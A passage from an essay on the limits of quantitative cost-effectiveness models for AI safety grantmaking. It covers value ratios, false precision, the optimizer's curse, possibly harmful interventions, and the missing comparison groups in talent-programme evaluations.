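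Whoever writes the program has to decide what the papers share. If B would still be useful after the agenda failed, this code and its narrow interval are both wrong.

A ratio can also be undefined or misleading when a value can be zero or negative. If B might be worthless, the program may divide by zero. If A is worth 4 and B is worth 2, the ratio is 2, but it is also 2 if A is worth −4 and B is worth −2, when A does more harm. Gooen's solution is to return a pair of distributions sampled jointly, one for each item, which keeps the signs. He noted that hiding the sign is sometimes convenient. Two people may agree that one project to develop meat substitutes has twice the effect of another but disagree about whether such projects do good, given their possible effects on insects.

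Recording both projects' values, rather than only their ratio, matters even when all the values are positive. Suppose a research agenda is equally likely to be minor or major. If it is minor, project A is worth 10 and project B is worth 1. If it is major, A is worth 100 and B is worth 500. B has the higher expected value, about 250 compared with 55 for A, but the ratio of A to B is either 10 or 0.2 and averages 5.1, which seems to favour A. The ratio leaves out how much is at stake in each case, while a pair of values on a common scale keeps that information.

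Several readers asked what the table of ratios adds. David Johnston pointed out that if the ratios are consistent, a single utility function (a rule that gives each item one number) can generate them all, so the table only displays that function again. Another reader observed that any one row is enough to produce the rest. Gooen agreed that the table is a way of presenting a utility function, provided that someone has kept the joint distribution, which describes how the values vary together. But he replied that lists of values in a single unit almost never include it. Joint distributions on an arbitrary scale are also hard to think about, and several contributors must first agree on the scale. With ratios, each contributor can start with the items they know and join the pieces later through any item they have in common.

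Johnston is right about the mathematics. The program above is a list of values in one arbitrary unit, with the draws lined up. Gooen offers a convenient way to store and combine such lists. It also removes contradictions like Yagudin's, since a function that divides one stored value by another gives the same answer whether two projects are compared directly or through a third. But this method doesn't collect a second answer, and Yagudin's two answers at least showed how unsure he was.

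### Use since 2023

The first substantial example was *Relative values for animal suffering and ACE Top Charities* (Sempere, 2023), which estimated the value of a year of life for a cow, pig, chicken or fish relative to a healthy human year. It used these estimates to value three reference projects, then valued other animal charities relative to those projects. Sempere rated the result's quality at one star out of five at most. When QURI launched Squiggle Hub later that year, *announcing squiggle hub* described its support for relative values as experimental, partially broken and undocumented. No AI safety funder appears to have published a relative value function for its grants, and QURI has since stopped developing software.

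Value ratios have been used more as survey questions. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* asked 50 people with experience in AI safety to value various goods relative to one extra technical researcher graduating from a training programme. The median respondent valued such a researcher as much as $125,000 given to a good grantmaker. A commenter estimated that one more place at MATS, one such programme, actually costs about a quarter or a fifth of the survey's rounded figure of $100,000, which would make a place worth much more than it costs. Another objected that the last person admitted is likely to be weaker than the typical graduate. The answers also implied that improving American AI policy by five percentage points was worth only about as much as 32.5 good video explainers. One reader found this wildly implausible, and another thought "five percentage points" was too vague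 to support any number.

Deep Funding has gone furthest in using ratios to move money, although it asks for single numbers instead of distributions. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, an account by the builder of its newer jury software, describes a trial in which the median juror judged one component five times as valuable as another. The single scale that best fitted all the answers had a median ratio of only 1.8, and the builder concluded that jurors exaggerate differences about threefold. But disagreement could explain most of that gap, because jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which component was better. If 72% of jurors favour one component by a factor of five and 28% favour the other by the same factor, two random jurors will disagree about 40% of the time and the geometric mean of all the answers will be about 2, even if no one exaggerates.

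Language models supplied many of the ratios in the later round. For each of 98 Ethereum projects, a model compared pairs of the outside software packages that the project relies on. It wrote arguments for both packages, then picked one and gave a multiplier. An optimiser then fitted one scale to the answers, much as Moss's regression does. In a related task, models imitating human jurors tended to choose the first option and to answer "five times" regardless of the components. The builder corrected this by giving the model a ratio calculated from existing scores and telling it to disagree less than 10% of the time, so its answers in that task mostly repeat those scores. The models named in the account date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Several software maintainers who checked the package rankings said that the model had nearly always found the three to five most important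 packages. However, they were correcting a table that already contained the model's weights, and might have produced a different list without it.

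## Do the numbers give false precision?

A funder who reads a cost-effectiveness estimate starts from numbers already on the page, as did the maintainers who checked the Deep Funding rankings. Critics accuse such estimates of false precision, which means stating a quantity more exactly than the evidence allows. They argue that the inputs are guesses, and that multiplying them gives a result with units and decimal places, like Sempere's 0.081% for GovAI, which looks like a measurement and which people then treat as one when they make decisions.

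Few people who build these models deny that the inputs are guesses. The usual defence is that nobody should mistake a range as wide as 1 to 1,000 for a measurement.

### The shape of a range is also a guess

An estimator who writes `1 to 1000` leaves the shape of the distribution to the software. For the same interval, the mean is about 287 with Squiggle's lognormal, about 500 with a normal distribution, and about 190 if every order of magnitude is equally likely and the distribution stops just outside the range.

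Wider ranges make the choice matter far more. Gavin Leech, commenting on Sempere's five-step plan in 2022, predicted that honest estimates of long-term impact would span seven or more orders of magnitude and include negative values. He expected everyone's distributions to be nearly flat and so look alike, even if their premises differed. Most readers would then give up on the distributions and compare the means. A lognormal with a 90% interval of 1 to 10 million has a median of about 3,200 but a mean of about 516 million, some fifty times the top of the interval. More than 99.9% of that mean comes from the 5% of cases above the interval, which the estimator may never have thought about.

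Sempere accepted that the ranges would be wide but thought evaluation could at least rule out dead ends. His example was Open Philanthropy's programme on American criminal justice, which made hundreds of grants worth more than $130 million over six years. Open Philanthropy then spun it off, explaining that GiveWell's top charities could do more good per dollar. Sempere believed any decent evaluation system would have predicted this. He may be right, but researchers can study what happens to prisoners and malaria patients, whereas they have no comparable record of averted catastrophes.

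Ranges can also mean different things to different people. One reader of Sempere's experiment on the 2018 grants pointed out that when value means a change in the probability of catastrophe, its distribution is a probability distribution over a probability. It was unclear which uncertainties belonged in the distribution and which in the probability. The reader imagined a line of research with an 80% chance of being misguided and useless. If it is otherwise worth `1 to 10` units, one estimator might multiply this by 0.2 and report 0.2 to 2, while another might keep the two cases separate and report 0 to 5. They believe the same thing, and both distributions have a mean of 0.8, but the first range makes some benefit look nearly certain.

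The reader would have preferred single numbers, and had mostly looked at those anyway, much as Leech predicted. Sempere replied that the choice depends on whether one wants the distribution of impact or its expected value. He also thought distributions expose disagreements and help estimate the value of further information. Both approaches are legitimate, but Sempere's instructions had not made clear which he wanted.

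### High estimates tend to be too high

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that some donors are wrong to take a rough estimate at face value on the grounds that it is as likely to be too low as too high. He compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Three reviews are weak evidence, so a sensible diner adjusts the first restaurant's score towards that of an ordinary restaurant.

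The diner's view of ordinary restaurants is a prior, meaning what one believes before seeing the estimate. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the adjustment for a prior and an estimation error that both follow bell curves:

```
best guess = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior
w = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)
```

Because cost-effectiveness varies by large factors, this is easier to apply to powers of ten. Suppose the true values of projects have a standard deviation of one power of ten, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of two. The weight *w* is then 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. If a project's estimated value is 1,000 (10³) times that of a typical project, the best guess of its true value is 10⁰·⁶, or about 4, times the typical value. (This is the median. The mean is about 33 times the typical value, but rare successes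 also raise the average across all projects to 14 times the typical value.) With unrelated errors of this size, the 170-fold gap between CAIS's social and its well-paid scientist would shrink to about threefold.

Choosing the option with the highest estimate adds to the problem. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered three options that are all worth zero, each estimated with a standard error of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect it to be worth less than its estimate.

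The options with the largest estimation errors are the most likely to rank first. The blogger titotal simulated 30 charitable projects whose true values all came from the same distribution in *The best cause will disappoint you*. Half of the projects were speculative, with errors four times as large as the others'. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and was usually the wrong choice. Donors who ignored the speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives. A reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worried that the same problem applies to AI safety research, whose value is much less certain than the short-term benefits of giving people cash.

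This doesn't show that speculative projects are worse, since in the simulation they were equally good on average. The formula corrected the bias almost perfectly there because titotal knew both spreads. With real projects, someone has to guess them. If the true values in the earlier example have a spread of three powers of ten instead of one, the best guess for the same estimate of 1,000 is about 120 instead of 4. The correction therefore adds another unmeasured input, which can change the answer thirtyfold. GiveWell does not apply the formula, but it does multiply the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13, largely because the evidence comes from a single experiment.

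The philosopher Toby Ord agreed with Karnofsky about adjusting estimates but objected to using bell curves for extreme claims. If someone claims a value of *X*, with an error as large as *X*, the adjusted value is *X* / (*X*² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so a larger claim lowers a project's adjusted value. Karnofsky welcomed this result, since he was also criticising the argument that charities working against human extinction must be best because so much is at stake. But the result depends on a prior under which enormous effects are almost impossible, and people who work on existential risk doubt that such effects are so unlikely.

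The optimizer's curse also affects funders who rank projects by gut feeling, because they too are choosing the highest of several uncertain estimates. titotal expected their errors to be worse than those of explicit models. In the comments on *The best cause will disappoint you*, Alexander Berger, who leads Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), wrote that the curse was an issue for his organisation too, and was one reason he favoured dividing money among several worldviews instead of following the highest estimate.

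### When a project might do harm

Shrinking a large estimate towards a modest prior makes a project look less good, but correcting other mistakes can change the estimate from a benefit to a harm. Leech called the considerations that cause such reversals "inverters". One might imply that a seemingly good project is harmful, and another that it is good after all, and there is no particular reason to think people will stop finding them.

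Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, gave an example in the discussion of *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (Eevee, 2023). He guessed that a campaign to regulate the training of advanced AI had a 4% chance of getting a law passed, and that the law would reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Multiplying these gives 400 microdooms averted. However, Larsen noted that the law might create a licensing body that soon served the companies it was meant to control, in which case the law could increase the risk by five percentage points. If these are the law's only two possible effects, a one-in-six chance of the bad one cancels the campaign's whole expected benefit, and a one-in-four chance means the campaign adds 200 microdooms on average. A lognormal distribution around 400 can't represent this possibility, however wide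 it is, because it includes only positive values.

Sempere answered Leech that the problem exists whether or not anyone writes down numbers, and that quantification only makes it visible. That seems right, since a funder who backs the campaign on instinct is also betting that the companies will not take over the regulator. Leech replied that intuition is the only check on a model's errors, because it takes everything into account and a formal model includes only some things. He also feared that people are bad at overriding a poor model even when their intuition is better. Sempere said that grantmakers would just need the skill to combine intuition with models.

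Anthony DiGiovanni objects to single probabilities altogether. His *Cluelessness* (2026) summarises a series of 2025 posts on "unawareness", the fact that many consequences of our actions have never occurred to us. He argues that our evidence about such consequences is too coarse to support precise probabilities, and would use a set of probabilities instead. In Larsen's example, someone might consider every probability of the bad outcome from 10% to 25% equally reasonable. The campaign's value would then range from 160 averted microdooms to 200 added microdooms.

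DiGiovanni uses the maximality rule for such cases. It permits an option unless some alternative is better under every probability in the set. Here it permits both funding the campaign and not funding it. DiGiovanni thinks that people who care impartially about all consequences face this situation with any pair of actions, and so have no justified preference between them.

Several critics resisted that conclusion. One argued that altruists should act as if their probabilities were precise. Another accepted that precise expected values are unjustified, but questioned whether people should also refuse to give a best guess. DiGiovanni also allows people to be unsure where the set of probabilities ends, so that 0.45 to 0.65 may be as acceptable as 0.42 to 0.66. *A Note Against the Maximality Rule* suggests that someone who goes that far might as well give up on modelling with probabilities.

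DiGiovanni applies the argument equally to informal judgement, so it gives a funder no reason to prefer intuition to a model. A modeller can respond to it by stating the probability of harm at which the answer changes sign. For Larsen's campaign this is one in six, and people who know how regulators behave can argue about whether the real chance is higher.

### Inputs that someone could measure

Some inputs are guesses only because nobody has collected the data. Models of training programmes, for example, depend on what participants would have done without the programme. In 2026 the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, in a field that had received at least $70 million. None had published a comparison with people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one published its full cost per outcome.

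If 80% of a programme's graduates go on to work in AI safety, but so do 60% of the applicants it narrowly rejected, the programme's effect is about 20 percentage points. A model that uses the 80% figure overstates that effect fourfold. The rejected applicants aren't a perfect comparison group, but they are much better than none. MATS, one of the more open programmes, reported that 30% of its alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters took this as a sign that many of them would have entered the field anyway. Even a graduate who would not have entered the field otherwise may take a job that someone equally good would have filled.

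Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants just above the admission threshold with those just below it. The programmes already have the scores, and much information about later careers is public. Most cohorts are too small to give a clear answer alone, so the programmes would have to pool their data.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated the programme in detail but had not published the results. He added that MATS aims to get people into the field faster and to recruit people who would never have entered it otherwise. In an earlier survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. When another reader suggested allocating places at random, Kidd objected that advanced AI might be only a few years away and that the best mentors would not accept weaker fellows. Comparing past applicants avoids both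 problems because it doesn't affect who gets a place.

Others pointed out that a few exceptional participants may account for most of a programme's impact, and a comparison at the threshold does not measure the programme's effect on them. Thomas-Walters answered that these people are also the most likely to have succeeded without help. The comparison would mainly show whether to admit 70 people instead of 60, which is useful to a funder but does not determine whether the programme should exist. The organisation ML4Good responded by publishing its own impact assessment and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

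Better data would still leave wide uncertainty. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), staff describe revisiting a grant and finding that it had done about twice as much good per dollar as they predicted. One of them, Alex Cohen, called the estimates behind such decisions "pretty noisy". A training programme could follow up in the same way and find a similar error in its estimate of how many careers it changes, but it couldn't check its estimate of how much those careers reduce existential risk.

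### Better than the alternative?

Sempere's standard, that a calculation need only beat the judgement it replaces, is modest but hard to test without knowing what the projects are worth. According to *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a post from April 2026, effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, including tools such as Squiggle, without any demonstrable improvement in decisions. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work had informed important decisions, many of them confidential. A reader answered that informing a decision does not necessarily improve it. Most of the money went to forecasting platforms and research, so the dispute is of little use for judging cost-effectiveness models, but supporters of those models have no better evidence that they improve decisions.

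The claim that models show where people disagree has more support. Larsen also estimated the value of a year's research by an average MATS scholar. He assumed that 3,000 person-years of work had solved 1% of the problem of aligning AI with human values, and that solving all of it was half of what was needed to avoid catastrophe. This gives 0.5 × 0.01 / 3,000, or about 1.7 microdooms. A commenter, CEvans, asked whether "half" meant that a solution would halve the risk or that it was half of the work required. This ambiguity would have stayed hidden if Larsen had only said that the research was promising.

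CEvans thought a final figure would mislead donors who did not know the field, and wanted charities to publish their own reasoning instead. Larsen called his estimates terrible but better than nothing, and thought ten hours of work on each could narrow the uncertainty considerably.

Vaguer wording would not help those donors much. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has written about forecasting, argued in 2020 that estimators should give their best guess and say how resilient it is, meaning how far they expect it to move with more thought or evidence. Readers can't learn either from a phrase like "fairly unlikely". Resilience also matters for deciding what to investigate, because new information is more likely to change a shaky estimate.

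### Whether funders use them

The charge of false precision also assumes that people act on the results, and there is little public sign that AI safety funders do. *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025) asked for estimates of how much $10 million to a particular organisation would reduce the risk of extinction. Michael Dickens replied that no evaluator making such estimates existed. He said that anyone making them would have to invent inputs that readers would dispute, and that changing the inputs would radically change the results. He still thought such estimates were underrated.

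Longview Philanthropy, which advises people giving more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, said in the same discussion that it does use cost-effectiveness estimates. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had previously worked at GiveWell, gave reasons for not building a public evaluator. The field changes so quickly that estimates soon go out of date, and probably few smaller donors would use them. Austin, of the funding platform Manifund, added that large funders gain little from publishing their analyses and expose themselves to criticism by doing so. Manifund later published an analysis of AI safety YouTube channels, but in April 2026 it was not preparing any others.

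People at Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Centre for Effective Altruism have used Squiggle, according to Gooen, who could not say much about their models. The most ambitious effort was at the FTX Future Fund, where Leopold Aschenbrenner built comprehensive estimates of the fund's grants. That project ended when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund, collapsed in 2022, and Gooen said nobody had attempted anything as ambitious since. Gooen found the tools' direct results less impressive than hoped, but thought the work looked better as experimental research.

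In the 2023 discussion, Gooen had also blamed the lack of an evaluator on the people involved. He said that a few funders supplied most of the money, people in the field were friendly and seldom evaluated each other candidly, and those who could do the job preferred to make grants or work on AI safety directly. Sempere largely agreed, and thought it had been a mistake not to invest more in evaluation seven years earlier.
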